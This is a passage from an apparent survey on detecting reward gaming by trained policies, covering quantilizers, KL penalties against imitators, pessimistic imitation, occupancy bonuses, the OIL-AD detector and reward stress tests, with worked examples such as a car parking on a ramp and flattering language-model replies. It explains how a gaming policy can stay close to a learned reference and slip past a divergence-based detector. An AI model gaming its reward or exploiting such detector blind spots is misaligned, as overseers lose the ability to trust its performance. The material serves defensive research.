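The guarantee weakens over repeated decisions. If a system picks from the top tenth on each of ten days, it can make a given ten-day sequence up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. Choosing a complete ten-day plan once keeps the factor at ten, but the system then can't react to events unless the plan already includes responses to them. The base distribution must also be safe. If 1% of human plans caused a crash, the guarantee would allow a crash probability as high as 10%.

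### Why an imitation may not be a safe reference

Quantilizers and KL penalties both need a base distribution, and in practice that distribution is often a learned imitation of a trusted person or program. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy close to the imitation may not be close to the original in situations the demonstrations never covered. Laidlaw and colleagues make the related point that a single unusual action can take a policy to states where a reference learned from human data is no longer a meaningful target.

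Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal learner called a *Bayesian imitator*. It keeps many hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves, weights each by its prior probability and how well it fits the demonstrations, and predicts with the weighted mixture. Suppose the demonstrations show driving without any roadworks. The hypothesis that the driver merges normally but waits on the ramp forever once roadworks appear fits them as well as a sensible hypothesis does. Its weight stays low only because the learner gave such an odd rule a low prior probability.

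If $\nu$ is this hypothesis, $w$ its weight when the roadworks appear and $\xi$ the mixture, then $\xi$ gives every sequence of actions at least $w$ times the probability that $\nu$ gives it. Hence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\xi)\le\log\frac1w.$$

The limit applies to the whole sequence, regardless of length. With a weight of one in a thousand, a policy that waits for 10,000 steps has a total divergence of at most 6.9 nats from the imitator, or 0.0007 per step. After the first few waits, the imitator assigns a high probability to the driver being the kind who waits, so it predicts more waiting. The policy's divergence from a real driver who merged with probability 0.1 at each step would be over 1,000 nats, but a detector that measured distance from the imitator would find almost nothing wrong.

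The same gap weakens a quantilizer's guarantee, which limits harm only relative to the imitator's behaviour. If the imitator would wait forever in one case in a thousand, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ might do so in one in a hundred, even if the real driver never would.

According to Cohen and colleagues, the weakness is that staying close to a Bayesian imitator excludes only actions the demonstrator is known never to take. They prefer the principle "Don't do anything I might never do", and achieve it in theory with a *pessimistic* imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently credible hypothesis assigns to it. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator for help.

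The table shows how this works with two credible hypotheses and invented numbers.

| Situation | Merge, first and second hypothesis | Wait, first and second hypothesis | Pessimistic merge | Pessimistic wait | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Roadworks | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

If the true description of the demonstrator is among the credible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator assigns each action a probability no higher than the demonstrator's. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. Cohen and colleagues prove that this holds with high probability if the imitator considers enough hypotheses.

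With this remedy, the pessimistic probabilities of merging and waiting add up to less than one, so there may be no policy close to them. A policy that doesn't ask for help has a divergence of at least 0.11 nats in the familiar situation above and at least 3.9 nats among the roadworks. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the continuing need for human oversight may be a serious drawback. Their imitator is also theoretical. It uses an explicit list of weighted hypotheses, which neural networks don't have, so the argument applies to a cloned driver or a pretrained language model only by analogy. The argument is still a reason to give little weight to a small divergence in situations missing from the reference's training data.

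### Measuring distance from a known gaming policy

An operator who lacks a trusted policy may be able to use one that games the proxy instead. Training on the proxy with no penalty often produces such a policy, and recognising one blatant case of gaming may be easier than certifying a policy as safe. The table gives the true rewards that Laidlaw and colleagues obtained when they turned their KL penalty into a bonus for diverging from a policy that games the proxy. The traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

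| Policy | Tomato grid | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known gaming policy | 2.35 | −57.4 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Bonus for different actions | 1.98 | −58.2 | −10.4 | −8.35 |
| Bonus for different states | 5.32 | −1.10 | −186.1 | −14.28 |
| Bonus for different states and actions | 5.59 | −1.07 | −93.2 | −14.23 |
| Trusted policy, for comparison | 5.86 | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |

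Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that the occupancy bonuses consistently avoid reward gaming. These bonuses greatly improved on the gaming policy in every environment, but beat the trusted policy only in traffic. The action bonus failed in the tomato grid and traffic, but has the best figures for glucose and the pandemic. Its glucose figure is hard to believe and may be a misprint, because training directly on the true reward reached only −43.4 thousand.

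These experiments concern training rather than detection. A detector built on the same idea would flag policies close to the known gaming policy, much as the sequential test for language models looks for a named alternative. It could miss a policy that exploits the reward in a different way, because that policy could be as far from the known one as an honest policy is.

### Learning from records of normal behaviour

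Sometimes people have records of normal behaviour but no policy to query. *OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector for this case that needs neither a reward nor access to the environment. One of the paper's motivating examples is a taxi driver who takes detours to raise the fare.

The method trains a network to predict the next action in normal records, and treats its raw scores for the possible actions as estimates of how good each action is. The average of these scores, weighted by the action probabilities, gives the value of a state. A second training objective pushes these values to rise steadily along each normal record, on the assumption that a competent agent gets closer to its goal. The detector then checks a sliding window of decisions for actions that score well below the best available, and for state values that don't progress as they do in normal records.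 Its F1 score was about 14% higher on average than that of existing methods.

This approach builds its own reference from the records, so it inherits any faults they contain. Wang and colleagues prove that values should rise along the best route when an agent receives a constant penalty per step until it reaches its destination. That proof does not cover insulin dosing, which has no destination. The method also requires a discrete set of actions, which rules out the insulin and traffic simulators in their usual form, though not the pandemic simulator or the tomato grid.

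### Checking the reward instead of the policy

Three of the six detectors that Shihab and colleagues combined need neither a trusted policy nor the true reward. One reduces the rewards in an episode to ten statistics, such as their variance and the number of sudden jumps, and flags unusual combinations. Another flags total scores far outside the normal range. The third checks the code that computes the reward for alterations and unauthorised access. The published precision and recall are for all six together, so they don't measure how well these three work without the others.

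These checks suit crude exploits, such as a software bug that yields an impossible score. They would probably miss the car parked on the ramp, because its average speed is high but possible and its reward code is intact. A real breakthrough could also set off the detector for unusual scores.

A stress test goes further by changing something that gaming depends on and measuring how much the proxy reward falls. For a language model, an editor could remove the flattery and decorative formatting from a reply, keep the content and score it again. A large drop would suggest that the reward came mostly from presentation. On the highway, an operator could send more cars to the ramp. In the invented figures used at the start, parking one car raised the average speed from 20 to 23.8 metres per second. If ten cars parked, the average would fall to 16.7, so parking would score lower than merging even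 if merging traffic slowed to 17.

Such a test needs no reference policy because it compares a policy's scores under two conditions, but someone has to guess what kind of change would expose the exploit. Raising the speed limit, for instance, would probably not remove the parked car's advantage.
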